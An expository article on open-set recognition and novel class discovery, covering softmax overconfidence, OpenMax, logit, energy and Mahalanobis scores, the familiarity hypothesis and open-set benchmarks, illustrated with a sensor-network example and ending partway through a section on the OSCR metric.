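# Open-set recognition and novel class discovery: rejecting unknown inputs or grouping them into new classes

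## What a classifier can do with a class it was never taught

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a list. Its builders fix the list during training, when they supply labelled examples of every class. In use, the classifier will sooner or later receive inputs from classes not on the list. Open-set recognition is the task of rejecting such inputs as "unknown" while still classifying the rest correctly. Novel class discovery is the task of grouping unlabelled inputs into what may be new classes.

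Researchers developed both tasks mainly on photographs, but the problem arises wherever inputs can belong to classes missing from the training data. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that identifies insects in freshwater samples so that scientists can detect environmental change. Some specimens will belong to species the classifier wasn't trained on. It will misidentify each of them as one of its training species, and the scientists will draw false conclusions.

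A known class has labelled examples in the training data, while an unknown class has none but appears when the classifier is in use. Liu and colleagues call the members of unknown classes "aliens". For example, a sensor network might record 10,000 events a day and pass them to a classifier with four known classes: people on foot, animals, cars and trucks. One event a day might come from an unknown class, such as a low-flying drone.

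### From input to probabilities

A neural-network classifier handles an event in three steps. Its layers first turn the input $x$ into an embedding $z$, a list of numbers that represents the input. Training tends to move inputs of the same class close together in this space, so the distance between two embeddings gives a rough measure of how alike two inputs are. A final layer then computes one raw score, or logit, for each known class $k$:

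$$o_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$$

The weights $w_k$ and the offset $b_k$ come from training. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The last step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

The classifier returns the class with the largest probability $p_k$. The *Softmax Regression* chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning* states that these probabilities must be nonnegative and sum to 1, "even on new data".

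The softmax divides 100% among the known classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. Suppose a passing truck produces logits of 2 for truck, 1 for car, 0 for animal and −1 for person. The softmax gives 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. Now a drone passes, and the logits are −3, −4, −5 and −6. Every logit is five points lower, so the evidence for all four classes is weak. But the output is still 64% truck, because the common factor $e^{-5}$ cancels out of the fraction and only the differences between logits affect the result. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) traces much of the weakness of deep networks on unknown classes to the softmax layer.

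A strange input seldom produces an even spread of probability, 25% for each class, that would mark it as strange. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point to the exponential, which grows so fast that a small rise in one logit changes the output a great deal. In the truck example, raising the top logit from 2 to 4 lifts that class's probability from 64% to 93%. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%, compared with 10% for an even spread over ten digits.

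A classifier can become more confident as inputs get further from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from rectified linear units, a very common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear. Far enough from the data in almost any direction, a single linear piece applies, so the gaps between the logits widen in proportion to the distance and the top probability climbs towards 100%.

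The same fault has a geometric form that predates deep learning. In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, described a classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds with a flat boundary. It labels anything on the dog side "dog", even a raccoon, no matter how far it lies from the dogs in the training data. They called the region far from all training data open space, and defined open space risk as the share of the "dog" region that consists of open space. They proposed training a classifier to minimise this risk together with its errors on the training data. Their own method adds a second plane parallel to the first and limits the dog region to the slab between the two planes.

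A classifier that declines to answer when its top probability is low can still accept unknown inputs. Engineers have built classifiers with this reject option for decades, but Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) argue in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* that these still assume a closed list, because they decline an input when it might belong to either of two known classes. An event halfway between car and truck is uncertain in this sense, whereas the drone is unknown, and its top probability may be 93%. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* summarizes this as "uncertain is not unknown", and it finds a catch-all "background" class insufficient too. Someone has to choose the examples for a background class, and a future unknown class need not resemble any of them.

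### What each task takes in and gives back

Scheirer and colleagues gave open-set recognition its first formal definition, which requires a solution to label an input "as one of the known classes or as unknown". Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, state the task in the form now usual for neural networks. Training uses labelled examples from a set of known classes $C$. In use, inputs come one at a time from either $C$ or a set of unknown classes $U$ that does not overlap with $C$. For each input, the system returns probabilities over $C$, assuming the input is known, and a separate score for whether it belongs to any class in $C$. A threshold on that score determines whether the answer is a class name or "unknown". *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on distinguishing closely similar classes, uses the same definition. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) brought open-set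 recognition to deep networks by introducing OpenMax, a replacement for the softmax that allows an "unknown" answer.

The classifier outputs only the label "unknown". *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (2026) contrasts open-set methods, which typically label a new thing as unknown, with assistants that must learn a user's own objects and therefore have to give each new one an identity. In the sensor network, a drone, an excavator and a rockslide would all be labelled "unknown", with nothing to show that they are three different things.

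Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2019) addressed that missing part in *Learning to Discover Novel Visual Categories via Deep Transfer Clustering*, which later authors treat as the start of novel class discovery. A discovery method starts with labelled examples of known classes and a collection of unlabelled inputs, all of which it assumes to come from new classes. It must assign every unlabelled input to a group and, if the number of new classes is unknown, estimate that number. The labelled classes help even though none of them occurs in the collection, because the method learns from them which differences matter. Without that guidance, grouping is ambiguous, because one can sort the same objects equally well by colour, size or shape. If the training labels separate cats from dogs regardless of fur colour, the network learns an embedding in which fur colour has little effect, so the method also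 groups the new animals with little regard to colour.

Discovering new classes requires a collection of unlabelled inputs and further training, as the procedure of Han and colleagues shows. They train the network on the labelled classes, then use it to compute embeddings for the whole unlabelled collection. They use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group the embeddings and place a centre in each group. Then they continue training the network on the unlabelled collection, adjusting the centres and embeddings together so that each input moves closer to the group it already most probably belongs to.

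The assumption that every unlabelled input is new rarely holds outside a benchmark, because someone would first have to remove all the known ones. *Generalized Category Discovery* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption. The unlabelled collection mixes known and unknown classes, and the method must give each input either a known label or a place in a new group. The paper's example is an infant looking out of a car window who has heard the words for dogs and cars but not for cats and bicycles, and who sees all four. When Vaze and colleagues adapted existing discovery methods to the mixed collection, the methods tended to overfit to the labelled classes. *Video Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) extends the task to video, with driving and surveillance as examples of settings where new classes appear after deployment.

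For anyone building a warning system, the most important difference between rejection and discovery is timing. Rejection needs only the current event, so the trained network can compute a score and raise an alarm at once. Most discovery methods need a collection of events and then further training. The sensor network receives one unknown event a day. If a method needed 30 examples to form a group (a figure chosen for illustration), collecting them would take at least a month, and longer if the events belonged to more than one class. Almost 300,000 known events would arrive in the same month. *Category Discovery*, a survey by He, Liu and Han (2025), lists an exception called on-the-fly discovery, which assigns new categories to inputs as they come in. The two tasks can also be done in sequence, and *MOSLD-Bench* (2026) tests text classifiers on such a combination, called open-set learning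 and discovery.

Three related tasks are easy to confuse with open-set recognition and novel class discovery. Anomaly detection separates abnormal inputs from normal ones without sorting the normal ones into classes, and often has to learn from data that may itself contain anomalies. Out-of-distribution detection flags any input that departs from the training data, whether the cause is a new class or a dirty lens. Zero-shot learning recognises classes that have no training examples by using descriptions or other information about them, so somebody must already know that those classes exist. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers use the names interchangeably and test methods with nearly the same set-up in different ways. The make-up of the test set therefore indicates which task a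 paper addresses more reliably than the title does.

### A new class, or a known class in new conditions

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses dog photographs to illustrate the difference between covariate shift and semantic shift. The training photographs show dogs sitting in front of grass. A new photograph of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background is an example of covariate shift, because the picture looks different but the correct label is still "dog". A photograph of a fox is an example of semantic shift, because no label on the list is correct for it, even though it may look much like the dogs in the training data. The classifier should return "dog" for the dog in the raincoat and "unknown" for the fox.

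An unfamiliarity score can reject a known class recorded under new conditions and accept an unknown class that resembles a known one. In a sensor network that identifies vehicles by their vibrations, a truck on frozen ground may produce vibrations unlike any in the training data, while an unknown vehicle on dry ground may produce almost the same vibrations as a truck. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) reports that open-set methods often classify everything out of distribution as unknown, which limits their use where conditions change. Such a method would reject many trucks on the first morning of hard frost, even though none of them belonged to a new class.

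Whether something counts as a new class also depends on how people drew up the list of known classes, which better scoring cannot change. In their paper on generalized category discovery, Vaze and colleagues note that a well-known collection of car photographs could be labelled equally well by manufacturer, model or variant. They conclude that the labelled data define the system of categories. For example, a make of truck that the sensors have never recorded belongs to a known class if the list includes "truck", but to an unknown class if the list consists of makes.

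### Detection rate, false rejection rate and AUROC

Plain accuracy is a misleading measure of rejection when unknown inputs are rare. A rule that never rejects anything would make the correct known-or-unknown decision for 9,999 of the sensor network's 10,000 daily events, an accuracy of 99.99%, but would miss every drone. Two separate rates avoid this problem. The detection rate is the share of unknown-class inputs that the system rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of known-class inputs that it wrongly rejects. If the sensor network has a detection rate of 80% and a false rejection rate of 5%, it rejects four of every five unknown events and one of every twenty known ones. Both rates, like the network, are invented for illustration.

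Both rates depend on the threshold. A stricter one rejects more drones and more trucks. To compare scoring methods without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false rejection rate at every threshold and take the area under the curve, the AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen unknown-class input scores as less familiar than a randomly chosen known-class input, so guessing gives 50%. If three known events have familiarity scores of 9, 7 and 4, and two unknown events have scores of 5 and 2, there are six pairs of one known and one unknown event. Five are in the right order (the exception is 5 against 4), so the AUROC is 83%.

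The digit classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested on noise shows why AUROC is a fairer measure than the raw probability. Its softmax probability averaged 91% on pure noise, which made it badly misleading as a measure of confidence. But most real digits scored even higher, so the probability still ranked digits above noise fairly well, with an AUROC of 90%.

Authors disagree about which inputs count as "positive", so published figures need careful reading. For Liu and colleagues, a false positive is a known input that the system rejected. Hendrycks and Gimpel compute some of their results with familiar inputs as the positive side, so a false positive in those results is an unfamiliar input that the system accepted. The AUROC is the same under either convention, but it doesn't show how a detector behaves at the one threshold its operators will use. Two detectors with an AUROC of 90% can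 differ widely in how many unknown inputs they catch at a false rejection rate of 5%.

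## Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

No rejection threshold can separate known from unknown inputs better than the score ranks them. Most proposed scores use the logits and the embedding, which the classifier has already computed. Some scores are higher for familiar inputs and others for unfamiliar ones, but this only reverses the sign.

### The cost of open space

Scheirer and colleagues began with a cost instead of a score. Their open space risk, the share of a class's region that lies far from all training data, has a short formula. Let $f(x)$ equal 1 wherever the classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere. Let $O$ be the open space, and let $S_O$ be a large ball that takes in both the class's training examples and the open space assigned to the class:

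$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Suppose an embedding is a single number, all the training trucks fall between 4 and 6, and anything from 3 to 7 counts as near them. If a classifier labels every value above 3 as "truck", its truck region covers 97 units of a ball running from −100 to 100. Of those units, 93 are open space, so the risk is 96%, and a bigger ball would bring it closer to 100%. Adding a second boundary at 8 shrinks the truck region to 5 units, only one of which is open space, and the risk drops to 20%.

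A region drawn tightly round the training examples would contain no open space, but the classifier would then reject many new trucks. Scheirer and colleagues therefore include a second term and minimise $R_O(f) + \lambda R_E(f)$, where $R_E$ measures errors on the training data and $\lambda$ sets their weight. They justify the penalty on open space by the principle of indifference, since far from the data there is no reason to prefer one label to another. They present the ratio as only one possible definition of $R_O$, and they do not specify how to measure distance or in which space.

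Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, extended open space risk to curved boundaries and many classes. They used class probabilities that fall as an input moves away from the known data, so a threshold on the probability confines each class to a limited region.

### OpenMax, step by step

OpenMax adds that property to an already trained network. It treats an input's logits for all $N$ known classes as a point in $N$-dimensional space. A photograph of a hammerhead shark tends to produce high logits for other sharks and low ones for baseballs, so the full set of logits contains information that the top logit alone does not.

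The first stage uses only training examples that the network classifies correctly. For each class $j$, OpenMax averages their logits to get a class mean, then measures the distance $d$ from each example to that mean. It keeps the largest distances (20 per class in the original experiments) and fits a Weibull distribution to them. The choice comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima and minima, in which the Weibull is one of a few shapes that extreme values tend to follow. The fit yields a shift $\tau_j$, a scale $\lambda_j$ and a shape $\kappa_j$, and with them an estimate of the probability that an input at distance $d$ is an outlier for the class:

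$$F_j(d) = 1 - e^{-\left(\frac{d-\tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}}$$

Below $\tau_j$ the probability is zero.

In use, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and revises the top $\alpha$ of them. The class at rank $i$ loses a share of its logit equal to

$$\frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\,F_{(i)}(d_{(i)})$$

so the leading class has the most to lose. The amounts removed add up to the logit of a new entry, "unknown", and an ordinary softmax over all $N+1$ entries gives the final probabilities. (The formula printed in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* has the bare exponential where $F$ belongs. Read literally, it would spare a class whose mean is far away, contrary to the paper's own description.)

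Take an event in the sensor network with logits of 6, 3, 1 and 0, and let $\alpha$ be 4. The softmax gives 94% truck. But the event lies far from every class mean, and OpenMax changes the result as follows:

| Entry | Logit | Outlier probability | Removed | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 6 | 90% | 4.05 | 1.95 | 2.7% |
| Car | 3 | 80% | 1.20 | 1.80 | 2.3% |
| Animal | 1 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.8% |
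| Person | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.4% |
| Unknown | – | – | – | 5.50 | 93.8% |

OpenMax rejects the input if "unknown" has the largest probability or if the winning class has a probability below a second threshold. The second test is necessary because the arithmetic works as intended only while the leading logits are positive. Removing a share of a negative logit raises it. With logits of −3, −4, −5 and −6 and an outlier probability of 100% for every class, the probability of "truck" rises from 64% to 74%.

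The original test of OpenMax used AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, with 1,000 known classes from ImageNet. The 80,000 test images included 15,000 from other classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, meaningless patterns that other researchers had generated to produce confident classifications. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than a softmax with the best threshold, a gain of about 4%. The settings came from a search that included sample images from outside the known classes.

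*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* also proves that thresholding the "unknown" probability limits open space risk in logit space. An unknown input whose logits fall close to a class mean is therefore not in open space, and the paper acknowledges that OpenMax is unlikely to reject classes that are only fine-grained variants of known ones.

### Four simpler scores

Three common scores need only the logits $o_k$, with no class means and no fitted tails. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline is the maximum softmax probability:

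$$S_{\text{prob}} = \max_k p_k$$

The maximum logit omits the softmax step:

$$S_{\text{logit}} = \max_k o_k$$

The energy score, which Weitang Liu and three co-authors proposed in 2020, combines all the logits. Energy itself carries a minus sign, so the familiarity score is its negative:

$$S_{\text{energy}} = -E = \ln \sum_k e^{o_k}$$

Consider one event with logits (9, 4, 2, 1) and another with logits (3, −2, −4, −5). The gaps between the logits are identical, so both events have a maximum softmax probability of 99.2%, and no threshold on that score can separate them. Their maximum logits are 9 and 3, and their energy scores are 9.01 and 3.01, so a threshold of 6 on either of these scores accepts the first event and rejects the second.

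The energy score and the maximum logit rarely differ by much. With $K$ known classes, the energy score is at least as high as the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most $\ln K$, which is 1.4 for four classes and 6.9 for a thousand. The gap is widest when all the logits are equal, so an input with weak evidence for many classes scores as more familiar under energy than under the maximum logit.

The fourth score uses the embedding $z$. Its builder computes the mean embedding $\mu_k$ of each known class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how far embeddings usually scatter around their class mean in each direction. The score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

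$$S_{\text{Mahalanobis}} = -\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$$

The matrix rescales each direction by how much the embeddings usually vary along it. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An event 10 units from the truck mean along the first direction has a squared distance of 1, which is ordinary, but an event only 5 units away along the second has a squared distance of 25.

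In 2022 Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer compared three of these scores. With six known and four unknown classes of small photographs, the maximum logit reached an AUROC of 88.3%, the maximum softmax probability 87.8% and the Mahalanobis distance 59.7%. With 1,000 known ImageNet classes and 1,000 unknown ones chosen to be hard, the figures were 73.2%, 71.8% and 51.5%, respectively.

The maximum logit outperforms the softmax probability by less than the example with 9 and 3 might suggest, and the way networks are trained may partly explain this. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the training loss, so the loss doesn't determine the logits' overall level. In Dietterich and Guyer's network, however, small initial weights and a penalty on large weights kept each feature's weights summing to almost zero across the classes. Ignoring the bias terms, each input's logits then also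 sum to nearly zero, so two inputs with the same differences between logits would almost never have very different overall levels.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis proposes a reason why a low logit would indicate a new class. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as detecting the absence of familiarity rather than the presence of novelty. A logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Many of those numbers act as feature detectors, which rise when a learned pattern is present and stay near zero when it is absent. An unknown object usually triggers fewer of them, so its logits are lower even if its new features don't contribute to the sum.

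In the network with six known classes, an image from a known class activated about ten features above a chosen level, and an image from an unknown class activated about six. For a more direct test, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight classes of objects. To find which features depended on the object, they blurred the object in each photograph and left the background sharp. They then traced each change in the top logit to individual features for 857 images from seven unknown classes. The absence of familiar features accounted for virtually all of the variation. In the image with the lowest top logit, this absence lowered the logit by 6.2 points, and all the other object-related features together lowered it by 1.3. The method overlooks features that respond only to outlines, because blurring leaves an object's outline intact, but the imbalance is large.

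If the hypothesis is right, a partly hidden familiar object should look unknown. Dietterich and Guyer tested an extreme case by blurring the known objects. The AUROC for telling known from unknown objects fell from 67% with sharp images to 54% with the known objects blurred.

The opposite error, accepting an unfamiliar input as familiar, is more serious for a warning system. If engine rumble, axle spacing and weight each add 3 to the truck logit, an ordinary truck scores 9. A drone whose motor triggers only the rumble feature scores 3, and the system rejects it. But a truck carrying an unfamiliar machine still scores 9, however odd the rest of the signal is. The maximum logit stays high whenever familiar and new features arrive together, and an adversary could exploit this by adding familiar features on purpose. Dietterich and Guyer recommend first locating the separate objects in an image,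 then scoring each one by itself. That helps with two objects side by side, but not with a single object that combines old and new features, and separating vibration signals is itself hard.

### The objection that the scores measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment of these scores can make them reliable. A distance score measures how unusual the embedding is, and a logit score measures how clearly the input supports one of the known labels. Neither is the probability that the input comes from outside the training classes, and a network trained only to tell known classes apart may lack the information to estimate it.

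In their simplest experiment, they trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the dogs' embeddings almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Using logits could not have helped, since the network computes them from the same embeddings.

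In a second small experiment, a network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it gave real trucks. A network can also have low confidence on images from its own training classes. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the network is rightly unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues compared only such photographs with images from outside classes, the logit scores had an AUROC of around 60%.

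They also tested 14 larger networks trained on the ImageNet classes, using three collections of outside images. They set each threshold so that the network accepted 95% of known inputs. On average, the networks accepted 66.5% of the outside images when scored by maximum softmax probability, and over 60% when scored by maximum logit or energy. They therefore detected only about one in three unknown images, far below the 80% assumed for the sensor network. At that rate, if one unknown event occurred each day, the sensor network would correctly flag about two a week.

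To estimate how much of this error a better score could remove, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of both known and outside images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest network tested, a version of DINOv2 trained without labels on an internet-scale collection of images, more than 5% error remained on the hardest collection. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a curved boundary would find. The actual scores did much worse than the linear classifier, for a different reason. The Mahalanobis distance counts every direction of the embedding, including many that are irrelevant to the new class. On four of the networks, picking the useful directions with hindsight raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. But directions that helped with one collection of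 outside images made detection worse on others, so nobody could have picked them in advance.

Two common remedies involve training on examples from outside the known classes, and both have drawbacks. The first adds an "unseen" class for these examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unseen class. It then recognised bottles and cans as unseen, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The second remedy, outlier exposure, trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it receives an outside example. This improved rejection on most collections of new classes, but it cut accuracy by more than ten points on known classes photographed under changed conditions. In the sensor network, that would mean more errors about ordinary trucks on frozen ground.

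The best argument for these scores is that their quality depends on the network's features, which have improved. In the same tests by Li and colleagues, a threshold on the maximum logit let through 80% of the unknown inputs in the hardest collection with ResNet-50, a standard network of moderate size, and 45% with the large DINOv2 network. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps. Networks that are more accurate on the known classes also tend to be better at rejecting unknown inputs.

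Part of the improvement may come from leakage. When Li and colleagues compared 54 networks, the best ones had been pretrained on a larger ImageNet collection, which was also the source of the hardest "outside" images. These networks had already seen the classes of those images, even though the classes were missing from the final list of labels.

Dietterich and Guyer's results suggest that leakage isn't the whole explanation. They trained one network on ten known classes and another on the same ten plus 80 others, none of which were among the ten unknown classes in the test. Although they used only the ten original logits for scoring, the AUROC rose from 75.7% to 88.6%. For the sensor network, the equivalent would be to train on labelled recordings of tractors, trains and other sources that don't interest the operators. This seems to me the most useful lesson in the dispute, because the extra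 training needs no examples of the threat.

### Unknowns that closely resemble known classes

Scores perform worst on unknown classes that are closely related to known ones. Lang and colleagues call this the "familiarity trap" and used the biological family tree to measure it. They trained networks on 745 bird species, starting from scratch so that pretraining could not have exposed the networks to the unknown species, and tested them on species increasingly distant from the known ones. For unknown birds of the same genus as a known species, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 68%. The equivalent figure for insects, with 1,501 known species, was 75%. AUROC generally rose with distance but dipped for plants and fungi, perhaps because plants often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs.

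No score was best at every distance. The maximum logit did best for close relatives of the known classes and over most of the range. For the most distant classes, disagreement among five networks trained from different random starting points worked better. The choice of score for detecting drones would therefore depend on how closely they are expected to resemble known vehicles. Lang and colleagues also tried training that discourages features shared by whole groups of species. This raised the AUROC for the closest birds from 68% to 70% but made rejection of distant classes worse.

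Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, trace the overconfidence to overlap between classes in the embedding, and note that methods based on distance to class centres fail there too. They add random noise to a trained network's weights and measure how much its output changes. In their data, the output changed more for known inputs than for unknown ones. This difference was also less clear where classes overlapped, so they added two classifiers that learn from the inputs already marked as unknown. This second stage delays detection because it needs a collection of unlabelled inputs. They also tuned the settings on validation data that included samples of the unknown classes, which a system facing a new threat would not have.

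Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, measure the most dangerous errors separately, by counting how many unknown inputs the system accepts among those to which the classifier gives a top probability of at least 90%. On photographs of aircraft, with 50 known and 50 unknown variants, replacing ResNet-50 with DINOv2 raised this share from 48% to 87% when inputs were scored by maximum softmax probability. The two systems were not using comparable thresholds, so the increase does not show that better features made rejection worse. The ResNet-50 system accepted and correctly classified only 10% of known aircraft, against 50% for DINOv2. The result does show that a stronger network can still be confidently wrong about most of these inputs.

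Their own method, EGUR-A, first lets the classifier propose a class and then tests whether the input belongs there. It makes four checks:

- whether the input is close enough to that class's training examples;
- whether it is clearly closer to them than to any other class's examples;
- whether most of its nearest neighbours carry the proposed label;
- whether the proposed class's centre is nearer than the next one.

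Each check yields a strength $s_j$ between 0 and 1. EGUR-A uses the lowest, so a good result on one check can't make up for failure on another. It combines this with a residual risk $r_{\text{res}}$, which measures how far the embedding lies outside the directions that known embeddings occupy:

$$r = w\,(1 - \min_j s_j) + (1-w)\,r_{\text{res}}$$

The system rejects the input when $r$ exceeds a threshold. Both the weight $w$ and the threshold come from known data alone.

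Chen and colleagues compared EGUR-A with other scores at equal false rejection rates. The strongest rival was ViM, an earlier score that also uses the residual. The last three columns give the share of confidently misclassified unknowns that each method accepted:

| Test images | False rejection rate | Maximum softmax probability | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
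| Aircraft | 70% | 33% | 10% | 7% |
| ImageNet, hard classes | 24% | 85% | 36% | 34% |

EGUR-A had the lowest share on all three sets, though its lead over ViM was small on two of them. When all unknowns are counted instead of only the confident ones, ViM accepted slightly fewer than EGUR-A on aircraft and ImageNet. The false rejection rates are a bigger problem. At the assumed rate of 5%, the sensor network would reject 500 known events a day, compared with about 2,400 at 24% and about 7,000 at 70%.

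EGUR-A also works on embeddings the network has already learned, so it cannot separate an unknown class from a known one if their embeddings completely overlap, as those of dogs and cats nearly did. Chen and colleagues suggest training on difficult examples that resemble the known classes, which would change the embeddings.

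## Testing a rejection method on open-set benchmarks

Nobody can collect examples of classes that have yet to appear, so an open-set tester hides some of the classes in a labelled dataset and trains the classifier on the rest. The test set then mixes new images of the known classes with images of the hidden ones. Since the tester knows every label, they can easily compute the detection rate and the false rejection rate.

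Until about 2021, most of these tests were small. CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten everyday classes, supplied six known and four unknown classes. TinyImageNet, the hardest of the usual tests, supplied 20 known and 180 unknown classes. Researchers typically repeated each test with five choices of unknown classes and averaged the AUROC.

### Choosing the unknown classes

Scheirer and colleagues described the difficulty of a test by its openness, which depends only on the number of classes. In its usual form, with $N$ known and $U$ unknown classes, it is

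$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2N}{2N+U}}$$

The CIFAR-10 test has an openness of 13% and the TinyImageNet test 57%. But the number of unknown classes affects the AUROC much less than how closely they resemble the known ones. Vaze and colleagues tested classifiers with 1,000 known ImageNet classes. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the openness from 18% to 59% but lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 points. Replacing 1,000 unknown classes that were very different from the known ones with 1,000 similar ones left the openness at 18% but lowered the AUROC by five to six points.

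Unknown inputs can also differ from known ones in ways unrelated to class. One of the older tests uses airplanes, cars, ships and trucks from CIFAR-10 as known classes and draws unknown ones, such as bees and porcupines, from a different dataset. Vaze and colleagues point out that a network might separate the two by low-level differences between the images. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, a 2025 paper on wildlife photographs, removes two such shortcuts. Its unknown species look like the known ones, and it puts all near-identical photographs in the training set so that classifiers aren't tested on near-copies of training images.

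Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, looked for a medical version of this problem. They trained a network to sort 15-second stretches of brain recordings into common types of epileptic seizure and tested it on four rare types. Every rare seizure came from a patient absent from the training data, so a score might reflect the unfamiliar patient instead of the unfamiliar seizure type. To check, they left one common type at a time out of training, then compared results on that type between new patients and patients whose other seizures the network had trained on. For one type, the energy score had an AUROC of 60% on new patients but 51%, close to chance, on familiar ones. Another type showed no such gap. The equivalent mistake in the sensor network would be to record all the trucks at one site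 and all the drones at another.

### An ordinary classifier, trained well

Vaze and colleagues asked whether the specialised methods of the time were any better than a well-trained plain classifier. On the standard tests, they first compared a plain classifier scored by maximum softmax probability with two versions of ARPL, a leading open-set method at the time. With the datasets pooled, accuracy on the known classes correlated with AUROC at 0.95. Pooling inflates this figure, because both scores are high on handwritten digits and low on TinyImageNet. But the correlation also held within ImageNet. Across networks of many designs, it was 0.88 for unknown classes close to the known ones and 0.63 for remote ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

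They explain this by calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is correct on 70% of the inputs to which it gives a probability of 70%. The usual training loss favours calibration, so a network that makes fewer errors should also have more trustworthy confidence, and low confidence should be a better sign of an unknown class. The link to unknown classes is an assumption, because calibration concerns only the known classes. Li and colleagues' small network is a counterexample, because it is accurate on its known classes but can hardly tell dogs from cats.

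Vaze and colleagues then improved the plain classifier without adding anything designed for unknown classes. They trained it for longer, varied the training images more, and used label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. On TinyImageNet, its AUROC rose from the 57.7% reported in earlier work to 82.7%. Switching to the maximum logit raised it to 83.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from training. The best specialised method had reached 79.3%. With the same improvements, ARPL reached 82.5%, and its average over six tests differed from the plain classifier's by 0.03 points. Better ordinary training could therefore have produced much of the progress that researchers had credited to open-set designs.

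Some training techniques improve accuracy but worsen rejection. *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (Jia, Kong and colleagues, 2024) examined CutMix, which pastes part of one training image onto another, and MixUp, which blends two images. On TinyImageNet, both techniques raised accuracy and lowered AUROC for all seven networks tested. AUROC fell by less than one point for ResNet-50. For VGG-13, an older design, CutMix raised accuracy from 80.7% to 84.0% but lowered AUROC from 80.5% to 74.9%. Jia and colleagues found that training on mixed images weakens a network's responses, which narrows the gap in logits between known and unknown inputs.

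Mixing doesn't always do harm, though. In tests reported in *SmoothOperator*, an open-set method called SpHOR rejected unknown birds, cars and aircraft better with MixUp than without it. MixUp may have done no harm here because SpHOR learns the embedding before training the classifier on it.

### The Semantic Shift Benchmark and OSCR

Vaze and colleagues also built a harder set of tests, the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and graded its unknown classes by how closely they resemble the known ones. For ImageNet, they measured resemblance on a tree of word meanings in which "elephant" lies below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". They added up the steps from each candidate class to all 1,000 known classes, then picked 1,000 distant classes for the easy split and 1,000 close ones for the hard split. The other tests use birds, cars and aircraft. The classes in each of these tests differ in one respect,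 such as bird species, so it is clear what makes a class new. They graded the bird classes by comparing 312 visual attributes, including bill shape and breast colour.

*Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) introduced three further tests of varying difficulty and noted that most metrics in use were not designed for open-set classification. AUROC, for example, does not measure whether an accepted input gets the right class name, so it does not fall if the sensor network accepts a truck and labels it "car".

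The open-set classification rate, or OSCR, takes the class name into account. For a familiarity score $S$ and a threshold $\theta$, it uses two shares:

$$\text{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{known inputs with the correct class and } S \ge \theta}{\text{all known inputs}}$$

$$\text{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{unknown inputs with } S \ge \theta}{\text{all unknown inputs}}$$

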